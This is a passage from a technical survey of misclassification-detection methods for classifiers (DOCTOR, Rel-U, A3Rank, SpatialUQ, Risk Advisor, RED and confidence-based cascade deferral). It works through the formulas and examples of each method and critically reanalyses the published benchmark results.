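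Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, proposed a score that needs no labelled examples. Their reason was practical: a good classifier makes few errors, so there will rarely be enough of them to train a detector. DOCTOR adds up the squares of the class probabilities,

g = p_1² + … + p_K²,

and rejects the prediction if (1 − g)/g exceeds a threshold. This ratio rises with 1 − g, so either quantity ranks the inputs in the same order. 1 − g is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the base model's output would differ. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely.

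For a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck, the output (0.7, 0.3, 0) has a score of 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) has a score of 0.465. Confidence is 0.7 in both cases, but DOCTOR ranks the second output as more suspect because the remaining probability is spread over two classes. This ranking isn't obviously right, because if the model's probabilities are accurate, both predictions have a 30% chance of being wrong.

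The theoretical case for the score starts from Chow's rule, which needs the unknown error probability e(x). Granese and colleagues prove that

1 − √g − Δ ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − g + Δ.

Here Δ is 2√(2·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities for that input and the model's predicted probabilities. If the two match, Δ is zero and the bounds are informative, but for confident errors the bounds are uninformative. In the earlier example, 200 inputs had a confidence of 0.99 and a 20% probability of error. For those inputs Δ is at least 1.85, so the bounds allow any error probability from 0 to 1.

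DOCTOR has two versions. The "totally black-box" version uses only the output probabilities. The "partially black-box" version first changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the uncertainty score, then scores the changed image. Finding that direction requires the gradient of the score with respect to the image, which black-box access does not provide.

Granese and colleagues tested both on pre-trained image classifiers. The table shows the error AUROC. The second column of scores is for confidence at a temperature of 1.3.

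| Dataset | Confidence | Confidence, T = 1.3 | DOCTOR, outputs only | DOCTOR with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.861 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0.930 |

With outputs only, squaring the probabilities improves on plain confidence by at most 0.002, and confidence at a slightly higher temperature does at least as well. To catch 95% of the errors on CIFAR-10, the version with gradients rejects 13.9% of the correct predictions, compared with 17.9% for the version without. But most of this gain comes from changing the image. When the researchers applied the same kind of change and scored the result by its top probability alone, they reached 0.948 on CIFAR-10.

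DOCTOR's large apparent advantage over confidence on text is probably an artefact. On Amazon reviews of fashion products, the published error AUROC is 0.897 for DOCTOR and 0.874 for confidence. When each method catches 95% of errors, DOCTOR rejects 27.1% of correct predictions and confidence rejects 50.1%. The paper also tests a variant that rejects when (1 − s)/s is too high, where s is the confidence. This variant ranks inputs in exactly the same order as s, so its AUROC must equal that of confidence. Yet the table gives the variant 0.897 on the Amazon reviews, and on CIFAR-10 it gives the variant 0.685 and confidence 0.938. A likely cause is that the evaluation tried only a limited set of thresholds, which would cut off each ROC curve at a different place.

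### A learned map of confusions

DOCTOR treats every pair of classes alike. Real classifiers confuse some pairs far more than others, and a monitor with some labelled data could learn which. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, do this with a score called Rel-U, for "relative uncertainty". It gives each pair of classes i and j a weight d_ij and computes

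Σ_i Σ_j d_ij p_i p_j.

The weights are non-negative and symmetric, and the weight of a class paired with itself is zero. If all the other weights are 1, the sum equals 1 − g, so DOCTOR is a special case.

To find the weights, Dadalto and colleagues run the base model on held-out data and separate its wrong predictions from its correct ones. They average the product p_i p_j within each group and set

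d_ij = max(0, λ · average over wrong − (1 − λ) · average over correct),

up to a constant that scales all the weights equally. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two groups. A pair gets a high weight if the model tends to divide its probability between those two classes when it is wrong, and a weight of zero if it does so more when it is right. There is no iterative training, only averages.

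Suppose λ is 0.5 and the averages for our three classes are as follows:

| Pair | Average over wrong | Average over correct | Weight | Weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Cat, truck | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Dog, truck | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

With the rescaled weights, the two scores rank outputs quite differently:

| Output (cat, dog, truck) | DOCTOR | Rel-U |
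|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.30, 0) | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.465 | 0.236 |
| (0.70, 0, 0.30) | 0.420 | 0.053 |
| (0.99, 0.01, 0) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| (0.99, 0, 0.01) | 0.020 | 0.002 |

A 30% chance of a dog now counts as a much stronger warning than a 30% chance of a truck. On CIFAR-10, Dadalto and colleagues learned weights that emphasized cats and dogs, which their classifier often confused.

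They measure the share of errors that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct predictions, so lower is better. In their main comparison, Rel-U does best in 11 of the 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method. For that comparison they tuned the temperature and the same gradient-based change to the image that DOCTOR uses. A second experiment leaves out the gradients, so it is the relevant one for black-box access. In the table below, the two middle columns come from the second experiment, after temperature scaling, and the outer columns come from the first.

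| Base model and data | Plain confidence | DOCTOR, no gradients | Rel-U, no gradients | Rel-U, tuned with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 28.2% | 27.7% | 18.3% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1% | 45.9% | 46.6% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8% | 23.0% | 24.2% | 14.1% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9% | 38.7% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | – | 55.4% | 53.0% | – |

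Without gradients, the learned weights perform almost no better than DOCTOR's equal weights on the two CIFAR datasets. Both are somewhat better than plain confidence on three of the four models, but the results for plain confidence vary by two to five percentage points between random splits. Temperature tuning, which needs no gradients, might close some of the gap to the last column, but the experiments do not separate its effect from that of gradients.

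On ImageNet, before temperature scaling, DOCTOR missed 76.0% of the errors and Rel-U missed 51.7%. The base model was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.41. After scaling, DOCTOR missed only 55.4%, and most of Rel-U's advantage was gone. Fitting a single temperature therefore helped nearly as much as learning a weight for each of 499,500 pairs of classes.

Rel-U does make good use of small samples. Dadalto and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the base model's hidden features, using the same labelled data. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, this network missed 33.6% of the errors, more than plain confidence did, although it had access to much more information. A few hundred errors may be enough to estimate some averages but too few to train a network with thousands of parameters.

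The map of confusions carries over to some kinds of distribution shift. The researchers estimated the weights on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on heavily corrupted ones, where ResNet-34's accuracy fell by 35 percentage points on average. With 1,000 clean images, which would have contained about 46 errors for 45 pairs of classes, the error AUROC was 0.81 in fog, compared with DOCTOR's 0.73, and 0.82 with defocus blur, compared with 0.75. With Gaussian noise, both methods scored 0.60. Presumably blur makes the usual confusions more frequent, while noise creates new ones. This comparison also omits plain confidence.

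### What remains at high confidence

The last two rows of the three-class example are the ones that matter for confident errors. Suppose the base model gives class k a probability s close to 1 and each other class j a small residual r_j. Products of two residuals are negligible, so the scores simplify:

DOCTOR: 1 − g ≈ 2(1 − s)

Rel-U: 2 Σ_j d_kj r_j

When the classifier is highly confident, DOCTOR's score depends almost entirely on that confidence. At a confidence of 0.99, the score lies between 0.0198 and 0.0199 however the classifier divides the remaining 1% among the other classes. DOCTOR can therefore rank a prediction at 0.99 as more likely to be wrong than a less confident one only if their confidences differ by about 0.00005 or less.

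Rel-U is more flexible because it weights each pair of classes separately. In the example, a residual on "dog" makes a confident "cat" prediction eight times as suspect as the same residual on "truck". But two confident "cat" predictions that both leave their residual on "dog" still get almost the same score, even if one of them is wrong. The score also shrinks with the residuals, so a threshold low enough to catch a cat–dog error at 0.99 also rejects every output that splits the probability more evenly between cat and dog. And because the weight of a class with itself is zero, Rel-U cannot record that a classifier is often wrong when it predicts "cat" with full confidence, although a table of error rates by predicted class could.

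Some of this is due to the formulas. A monitor that used the logarithms of the probabilities could easily distinguish a residual of 0.0001 from one of 0.000001. But if the interface rounds to two decimals, many confident outputs become identical, and no formula can separate them. The later section on distances in feature space discusses whether the hidden layers still distinguish such images.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe two photographs of dogs in *A3Rank*. The classifier recognises one correctly with confidence 0.980 and calls the other a cat with confidence 0.971. DOCTOR's scores for them are 0.040 and 0.057, and a threshold that separated the two would also reject a great many correct predictions.

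### Asking again with altered copies

A monitor can get more information from a black box by querying it more than once. Two images with identical outputs may get different outputs after a small change, such as a shift or a flip. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* already used this idea in 2018, but A3Rank applies it specifically to errors that have passed a confidence threshold. A3Rank needs one query for the original image and one for each altered copy. It also assumes some knowledge of how the base model was trained, because the alterations should be ones that the model learned to ignore.

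Lower A3Rank scores are more suspect. In an example from the paper, the base model sees a bird with a confidence of 0.95. Of four altered copies, it classifies two as cats, one as a bird and one as a third class. Cat is therefore the majority class among the copies. The score combines the following parts:

- It starts from the original confidence, 0.95.
- The copy that agrees on "bird" adds its margin of bird over cat, 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60.
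- The copy with the third class subtracts that class's margin over bird, 0.36 − 0.27 = 0.09.
- Each cat copy subtracts its own margin of cat over bird, plus the original image's margin of bird over cat, 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. The two copies subtract 1.28 and 1.37.

The total is −1.19, far below the score of a typical prediction at 0.95. The 0.93 enters once for every copy in the majority, so when most copies disagree with the original prediction, higher confidence in that prediction lowers the score further. If all copies agree with the original, every term except the first is zero and the score equals the confidence. A3Rank therefore can't detect a confident error any better than a confidence threshold can if every altered copy gets the same wrong label.

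Wei and colleagues tested A3Rank with ResNet20, a small image network, on images with simulated snow, frost, fog or changed brightness. They made these from the base model's own training images, so the test is somewhat artificial. They do not state how many copies they used per image, so the number of queries needed is unclear. On CIFAR-10, they ranked 50,000 images with each method and counted the errors with confidence above 0.9 among the 5,000 most suspect. A3Rank found 270, the best competing method found 119, and DOCTOR's score, which software testers call DeepGini, found none.

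The zero means little because DeepGini selects the least confident images first and used up its 5,000 selections before it reached a confidence of 0.9. The published ratios imply roughly 2,200 errors with confidence above 0.9 among the 50,000 images, so a random tenth would contain about 220, not far below A3Rank's 270. On CIFAR-100, A3Rank found only 37, and a random tenth would contain more than that if over 8.4% of the images had a confidence above 0.9, which is very likely.

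These counts are unfair to A3Rank in another way, because low-confidence errors took up most of its 5,000 places. About 3,400 of the 5,000 images were errors and about 1,600 were correct predictions. Even if all the correct predictions had a confidence above 0.9, errors would make up at least 14% of the confident images that A3Rank selected, compared with 5.8% of all images above 0.9. On CIFAR-10, disagreement between copies therefore seems to go along with error even at high confidence, which the published results of Scholz and colleagues could not establish for their monitor.

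But a stricter threshold might do just as well. Errors are probably more common just above 0.9 than near 1, so rejecting the least confident images above 0.9 would also catch errors at a higher rate than the average 5.8%. The paper does not compare the two methods on images above 0.9 when both reject the same number.

The second stage of A3Rank, a detector that learns from the errors found in this way, needs more than black-box access because it profiles the base model's internal states. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark it rejected 93% of the errors made with confidence above 0.9. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many correct predictions it also rejected, since a detector that rejected everything would score 100%. Wei and colleagues do not report that number, and refer instead to the low false alarm rate in the paper that introduced the detector.

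### Comparing an image with its parts

*SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) uses crops instead of altered copies. It cuts each image into four quadrants, adds a fifth crop from the centre, and enlarges each crop to full size. The base model classifies the whole image and the five crops, so each input requires six queries. The method then averages the crops' outputs and compares the average with the output for the whole image.

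The main application is chest X-rays, where the base model reports a separate probability for each of 14 diseases. For each disease, the method computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probability on the whole image and the average probability over the crops. This is the average of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the midpoint. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, it is about 0.003. The SpatialUQ score is the average divergence over all 14 diseases, so a high score means that the predictions for the whole image and the crops differ.

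The score is meant to predict failures, which Mahbub and colleagues define using each image's Brier score, the mean squared difference between the 14 probabilities and the true answers of 0 or 1. An image fails if its Brier score is in the highest quarter of the test set. Exactly 25% of images therefore fail, however good the base model is, and an image can fail solely because its probabilities are badly inflated. As with the loss labels of Scholz and colleagues, the target mixes errors with problems that calibration might fix.

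For the main base model, DenseNet-121, inflated probabilities seem to be a large part of the problem. Its average Brier score is 0.52, while always predicting 0.5 would give 0.25. Hernia is by far the worst case, with a score of 0.94, which means the model assigns a high probability of hernia to nearly every patient. Mahbub and colleagues trained the model with extra weight on rare diseases, which would have this effect. Recalibrating the probabilities for each disease separately would be the obvious first step, and it would change which images count as failures.

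SpatialUQ reaches a failure AUC of 0.784 on the 25,596 X-rays in the test set. Confidence reaches only 0.401 and entropy, a measure of how undecided the output is, 0.177. An AUC of 0.177 is far from the chance level of 0.5, although the paper describes both results as close to chance. Failures usually have lower entropy than correct outputs, so treating low entropy as suspect would give an AUC of 0.823 with a single query. For each of four base models, the table shows the better of entropy and confidence, both reversed in this way. "Fusion" is a logistic regression that Mahbub and colleagues trained on labelled images to combine SpatialUQ, entropy, confidence and a simpler measure of the difference between the whole and the parts.

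| Base model | SpatialUQ, six queries | Reversed one-query score | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.784 | 0.823 (entropy) | 0.832 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.784 | 0.879 (entropy) | 0.871 |
| CLIP | 0.825 | 0.905 (confidence) | 0.883 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.899 | 0.794 (confidence) | 0.925 |

For three of the four models, the reversed score beats SpatialUQ with a sixth of the computation, and for two of them it also beats the fusion. A user would need some labelled images to learn that the score should be reversed, but the fusion needs labels too. For DenseNet-121, removing entropy from the fusion lowers the AUC by 0.044, the most of any component, while removing SpatialUQ lowers it by 0.005.

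On ImageNet, where each image has one correct class, confidence works well, as it usually does, and SpatialUQ does much worse. Across three networks, SpatialUQ reaches an AUC of 0.641 to 0.717, compared with 0.913 to 0.923 for confidence. The fusion reaches 0.917 to 0.937, so the extra queries may add a little. It is unclear what these figures measure, because one passage in the paper defines failure on ImageNet as a wrong top class and another applies the Brier cut-off to all datasets. The paper doesn't report results for high-confidence predictions alone under either definition.

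Cropping also causes problems for small findings. SpatialUQ's AUC is above 0.97 for pneumonia and edema, which tend to affect large areas of the lung, but only 0.368 for nodules, which is worse than chance. A nodule is small, so most crops do not contain it. When the base model correctly finds one on the whole image, those crops disagree, and the score rises even though the prediction is correct. Using 16 crops raised the AUC for nodules to 0.589 but required 17 queries per image.

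How well the score works on data from other hospitals depends on how different the data are. Without retraining, SpatialUQ's AUC fell to 0.708 on CheXpert, an American collection of X-rays, and to 0.614 on VinBigData, a Vietnamese one. On VinBigData, the rank correlation between the SpatialUQ score and the Brier score was only 0.027. Mahbub and colleagues suggest measuring this correlation on a small labelled sample before deployment and treating a value below about 0.15 as a sign of severe shift. But one of their ImageNet classifiers, ConvNeXt-Tiny, has a correlation of 0.139 on the ordinary validation images, so a low value can also mean that the score works poorly for that model even without shift.

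## Error predictors that read the inputs: Risk Advisor, RED and learned deferral

A monitor that reads the inputs can tell two inputs apart even when the base model returns the same probabilities for both. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum described such a monitor, Risk Advisor, in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021). Scholz and colleagues trained another in 2022 on labels derived from the loss. Risk Advisor used simpler labels, and Lahoti and colleagues tested it much more widely.

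In one of their motivating examples, a classifier of clothing images mislabels a shirt with a confidence of 0.94, even though its training data include hardly any shirts like that one. The high confidence does not reflect how unfamiliar the shirt is.

### How Risk Advisor scores an input

Training starts with the base model's own training data. Each example x gets the label z = 1 if the base model classifies it wrongly and z = 0 otherwise. This takes more than black-box access, because a company that sells a classifier may not share its training data. Held-out examples, which Scholz and colleagues used, could take their place and might even be better. (A later section returns to that choice.)

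Ten models then learn to predict z from x. Each consists of 100 or 1,000 small decision trees built by gradient boosting, in which every new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree trains on a random sample of between a quarter and three quarters of the data, and each model starts from a different random seed. The ten models' predictions should therefore be similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are sparse.

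For a new input, model m estimates an error probability p_m, and p is the average of the ten estimates. Lahoti and colleagues measure uncertainty with the entropy of a yes-or-no event,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. They split the entropy of the average into two parts:

noise = average of H(p_m)

disagreement = H(p) − noise

The technical names are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Noise is high where every model considers both outcomes likely, for example near a class boundary where right and wrong predictions mix. Disagreement is high where the models are fairly sure of different answers. The risk score adds everything up:

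risk = p + disagreement + noise

Here are two inputs with the same average estimate:

| Estimates of the ten models | p | Noise | Disagreement | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Five at 0.05, five at 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 1.18 |

The risk scores are equal because noise and disagreement add up to H(p) by definition. The score is therefore p + H(p), which depends only on the average, not on whether the ten models agree. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that a designer could give disagreement more weight, but they weighted all parts equally in their experiments.

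The score rises with p until p reaches 2/3 and then falls, so an input that the base model certainly gets wrong has a score of 1, the same as an input with an error probability of about 23%. The formula comes from Fano's inequality, by which the uncertainty about the true class is at most H(p) + p log₂(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With three classes, this bound is exactly the risk score. It falls as p approaches 1 because a prediction that is certainly wrong rules out one class, which makes the true class easier to guess. But a monitor's score should keep rising, since its purpose is to detect wrong predictions. The flaw probably matters little in practice, because few inputs will have an estimated error probability above 2/3, and below that level ranking by risk is the same as ranking by p.

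The separate parts can still help diagnose errors. In tests on synthetic data, p was high where a linear classifier could not fit a circular boundary, noise was high where two classes overlapped, and disagreement mostly rose with distance from the training data. The respective remedies are a more flexible model, a human decision and more data.

### Large gains on tables, small gains on images

Lahoti and colleagues tested Risk Advisor on three image datasets and six tabular ones, with base models from six families. For each of the 27 combinations they compared its error AUROC with that of the base model's own score. Risk Advisor was better in 23, equal in three and worse in one. The size of the gain varied a great deal:

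| Base model | Data | Own score | Risk Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a large image network | CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Small image network | Fashion-MNIST | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Small image network | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Small neural network | Census income | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | Census income | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Small neural network | Law school | 0.76 | 0.77 |
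| Logistic regression | Law school | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Small neural network | White wine, then red | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | Heart disease, new regions | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A neural network's own score is its plain confidence. For random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, the own score is an uncertainty measure that other researchers designed for forests. The random forest's rise in AUROC from 0.75 to 0.87 on census data is therefore a gain over that measure, not over a confidence threshold. Plain confidence may have been a stronger baseline, since the other three classifiers' own scores had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.83 on the same data.

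The image results are also hard to call a clear success. Plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 on CIFAR-10, which is low; Granese and colleagues measured 0.938 with a different network. This base model therefore left an unusual amount of room for improvement, but the gain was only 0.02. That gain is an average over five runs, and Lahoti and colleagues don't report the spread between them.

They also tested how much accuracy the system gains when it passes the most suspect inputs to an oracle that is always right. They summarised this as a *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 0 for a random ranking of the inputs and 1 for a perfect one. This ratio always equals twice the error AUROC minus one, so the test repeats the earlier comparison on another scale and isn't independent support. For the random forest on census data, 2 × 0.87 − 1 gives the published ratio of 0.74.

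Two things could explain why the method suits tables so much better than images. First, boosted trees are among the strongest methods for tabular data but a poor match for raw pixels, where a single value carries little information without its neighbours. Second, the tabular tasks have only two classes. If the base model predicts that a person earns a high income, the probability of an error is the probability that the person does not. A monitor that is better than the base model at the original task can therefore find errors by redoing the task.

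The law school results fit this explanation. The task is to predict whether a candidate passes the bar exam. Risk Advisor gains 0.13 when the base model is a logistic regression, which can draw only linear boundaries, but 0.01 when it is a neural network. On census data, Risk Advisor gains nothing with the neural network. Gollakota and colleagues likewise found almost no gain from a loss predictor when the base model was well calibrated. Lahoti and colleagues do not report how well boosted trees would do on the original tasks. A user would want to know this before adding a monitor, because trees that classify better than the base model could replace it, or serve as a second opinion if the base model has to stay.

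### New regions and unseen groups

Four of the tabular tests involve distribution shift. In the wine test, the base model learned to recognise good white wines and then judged red ones. When the base model was a neural network, its confidence predicted errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. Risk Advisor reached 0.75, although it too had trained only on white wine. In the heart disease test, the base model learned from patients in Cleveland, and the test set added patients from the United Kingdom, Hungary and Switzerland. Risk Advisor did better than the uncertainty measures of three base models but worse than the forest's, with 0.72 against 0.75.

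In the other two tests, Lahoti and colleagues removed women from the census training data and Black candidates from the law school training data, then tested on everybody. For every base model, Risk Advisor's AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its value with no group removed. The change may have been small because the shift was mild, rather than because Risk Advisor is robust. The published figures also combine the removed group with everyone else, so they do not show how well the monitor catches errors about the removed group.

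Disagreement between the ten models is supposed to reveal unfamiliar inputs. Here is how well it separated them from familiar ones, as an AUROC for that task:

| Unfamiliar inputs | Disagreement, range over four base models |
|---|---|
| Red wine | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Patients from new regions | 0.54 to 0.74 |
| Black law school candidates | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| Women in census data | 0.48 to 0.57 |

Red and white wine differ chemically, and the decision trees respond to the difference. For women in the census data, however, disagreement among the models performs close to chance. Lahoti and colleagues write that disagreement always scores above 0.5, but their table includes a score of 0.48. The weak result for women may be partly because a decision tree cannot split on a feature that never varies in its training data. The ten models were trained only on men, so the column recording sex has no effect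 on any of them.

Disagreement also helped choose which new examples to label. On the heart data, Lahoti and colleagues used it to pick a fifth of the spare labelled examples, then retrained a logistic regression with those examples added. Its accuracy on the new regions rose from about 60% to 90%. With other selection methods, accuracy stayed near 70% even after twice as many examples were added. This helps only people who can retrain the classifier.

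None of these tests separates confident errors from other errors. Risk Advisor's formulas also leave out the base model's confidence, so the ten models have to learn from the input everything the confidence already shows, which would be a lot for images.

### RED: learning a correction to the confidence

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, keep the confidence and learn only what to add to it or take away. Their method is RED, short for residual-based error detection. The target is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and the *residual* r is the target minus the confidence:

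| Prediction | Confidence | Target | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Correct | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Wrong | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |

Confident errors have the largest residuals, so they influence the fit most. With the loss-based labels of Scholz and colleagues, by contrast, the last three rows would all have the same label.

A Gaussian process learns the residuals. It is a statistical model that predicts the value at a new point from the values at similar training points, and it also reports how uncertain that prediction is. A function called the kernel, k, measures the similarity. RED adds two kernels, one for the inputs x and one for the base model's full vector of class probabilities, σ:

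k = k_in(x, x′) + k_out(σ, σ′)

Let K be the matrix of similarities between all training examples, k* the list of similarities between the new example and each training example, and v the variance of the noise in the residuals. The predicted correction and its variance are then

correction = k*ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ r

variance = k(new, new) − k*ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k*

where r is now the list of training residuals and I is the identity matrix. The detection score is the confidence plus the correction, and a low score means that the prediction is suspect.

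Suppose, for example, that the only training example is an error at confidence 0.99, its similarity to itself is 1, and v is 0.25. A new prediction has confidence 0.98 and similarity 0.8 to this error. The correction is 0.8 × (−0.99) / 1.25 = −0.63, so the score drops to 0.35, with a variance of 0.49. If the similarity were 0, the correction would be 0, the score would stay at 0.98 and the variance would be 1. In real data, most neighbours of a confident prediction are correct predictions, which move the correction towards zero.

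Computing with K directly becomes too slow for large datasets, so RED uses an approximation. It trains on the base model's training and validation data. Once trained, it needs access only to σ and x.

### What 125 datasets show

Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with seven other scores on 125 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data. They trained a neural network on each dataset ten times, with a new random split into training and test data each time. Ranked by error AUROC, with 1 as the best possible rank, the average positions were as follows:

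| Score | Average rank |
|---|---|
| RED | 1.65 |
| Plain confidence | 2.80 |
| Entropy of the outputs | 3.26 |
| Trust Score, based on distances to training examples | 3.76 |
| Introspection-Net, a network that reads the logits | 5.71 |
| ConfidNet | 5.97 |
| Gaussian process without RED's changes | 6.24 |
| DNGO, an earlier Bayesian method | 6.57 |

Plain confidence, which the base model outputs anyway, came second and did better on average than four trained detectors, including a Gaussian process without RED's changes. This is fairly strong evidence for using confidence as a starting point, but that isn't enough by itself. When Qiu and Miikkulainen kept the residuals but replaced the Gaussian process with a Bayesian linear regression, the results were significantly worse on 88 datasets by AUROC and significantly better on none.

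By AUROC, RED was significantly better than plain confidence on 61 datasets, significantly worse on one and not clearly different on 60. By *average precision*, it was significantly better on 87, worse on none and not clearly different on 35. To compute average precision, we go down the list of predictions from the most suspect, note the share of predictions so far that are errors each time we reach another error, and average those shares.

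Confident errors start near the bottom of a list that ranks predictions from most to least suspect. Moving one of them to the middle would raise the AUROC considerably but barely change the average precision, because many correct predictions would still rank above it. A gain that is clearer in average precision than in AUROC may therefore come mostly from better ordering among predictions that already had low confidence. Qiu and Miikkulainen give no results by level of confidence, so this is only a guess.

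Their conclusion that there is "almost no risk" in adding RED holds for these datasets, where it almost never made the ranking worse, because the correction shrinks to zero when the training data offer no relevant examples. The largest relative gains over confidence came where the base model made few errors. That is encouraging, since good classifiers make few, but average precision starts out low when errors are rare, so even a small absolute gain looks large in relative terms. If the base model makes no errors on the training and validation data, RED has nothing to learn from, so they recommend setting aside data that contain at least one error.

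Tests on larger networks used the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows average precision in percent.

| Base model and data | Plain confidence | Entropy | Trust Score | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 48.8 | 48.1 | 51.2 | 52.5 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 73.4 |

RED is best in every row, by a statistically significant margin. However, every method in this comparison took the base model's logits as input instead of the images. That made the comparison fair, but it meant that RED read only outputs, like the detectors in the previous section, so the result does not show that reading an image helps. On CIFAR-100, entropy achieves about 70% of RED's improvement over confidence without any training. Qiu and Miikkulainen did not compare RED with confidence with a tuned temperature, which might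 have closed more of the gap.

### Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

The variance in RED's output has a separate use, which Qiu and Miikkulainen tested by adding two kinds of artificial input to the test sets of the 125 datasets. The first kind was random noise on the same scale as the real data. The second was *adversarial* inputs, which are training examples with tiny changes chosen to make the base model misclassify them with the highest confidence.

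The variance detected both random noise and adversarial inputs, doing significantly better than plain confidence on 101 datasets for noise and 122 for adversarial inputs. The variance is low only when an input resembles the training data in both its features and the base model's resulting probabilities. An adversarial input has nearly the same features as a training example, but the base model's output for it is completely different.

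RED's ordinary detection score did much worse than the variance, which was significantly better on 100 datasets for noise and on 122 for adversarial inputs. The gap arises because RED adds its kernels, which makes its correction the sum of one term that depends on the input and another that depends on the output probabilities. For an input far from all training examples, the input term vanishes. If the output looks like an ordinary prediction at 0.99, the output term is also close to zero, since most such predictions were correct, and the score stays near 0.99. A user who wants to catch these errors has to set a second limit, on the variance, and accept whatever correct predictions it rejects.

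In a more realistic test, Qiu and Miikkulainen showed photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. The variance detected them with an average precision of 86.3%, compared with 83.0% for confidence, a much smaller lead than one might expect from the counts for the artificial inputs.

The adversarial inputs in these tests targeted only the base model. A monitor is also a learned model, so adversarial inputs can mislead it too. Good results on these tests therefore do not show that a monitor would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

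### When the backup can be wrong too

The monitors described so far predict only whether the classifier is wrong. But the doctor, backup sensor or larger network that takes over a rejected case also makes errors, and may make them on the same inputs as the classifier.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, work out what the best rule is in this situation. They study cascades, in which a small, cheap model handles most inputs and defers the rest to a larger one. Both models are already trained and stay fixed. Let e₁(x) and e₂(x) be the error probabilities of the base model and the second model on input x, and let c be the cost of calling the second model, in units of one error. The best rule defers exactly when

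e₁(x) − e₂(x) > c.

If the second model is never wrong, this is Chow's rule. In general, though, the right inputs to defer are those on which the second model is *better*, which need not be those on which the base model is bad. Take three photographs and a second model that specialises in dogs:

| Photograph | e₁ | e₂ | Saving in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A truck | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
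| Something too blurred to identify | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A rule based only on the base model defers the blurred photograph first and the truck second. Deferring the blurred photograph uses the second model for no benefit, and deferring the truck makes an error more likely. Only the dog should go to the second model.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by e₁ alone is enough whenever it gives the same order as ranking by e₁ − e₂. The simplest such case is a second predictor with the same error probability on every input, such as a human expert who is almost always right.

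Their theorem assumes that the confidence equals the base model's true probability of being correct on each input. A reported confidence of 0.99 on an input where the base model is usually wrong violates that assumption, even if the second model is perfect. A learned rule could therefore beat a confidence threshold either because the confidence is a poor estimate of e₁, which Risk Advisor and RED try to correct, or because e₂ varies between inputs, which is the main concern of Jitkrittum and colleagues.

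### Learning where to defer

The obvious way to estimate e₂(x) is to run the second model and look at its confidence. But once the second model has run, the cost is already spent. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small network on held-out data to predict the benefit in advance. They try three targets:

- *Diff-01* is 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the base model is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong.
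- *Diff-Prob* is the probability that the second model gives to the true class, minus the probability that the base model gives to it.
- *MaxProb* is the second model's confidence. When in use, the system subtracts the base model's actual confidence from the predicted value and defers if the difference is large enough.

The network could in principle use the inputs, but in the experiments it used only the base model's class probabilities, to save computation. It therefore has a new target compared with the detectors in the previous section, but uses no new kind of information.

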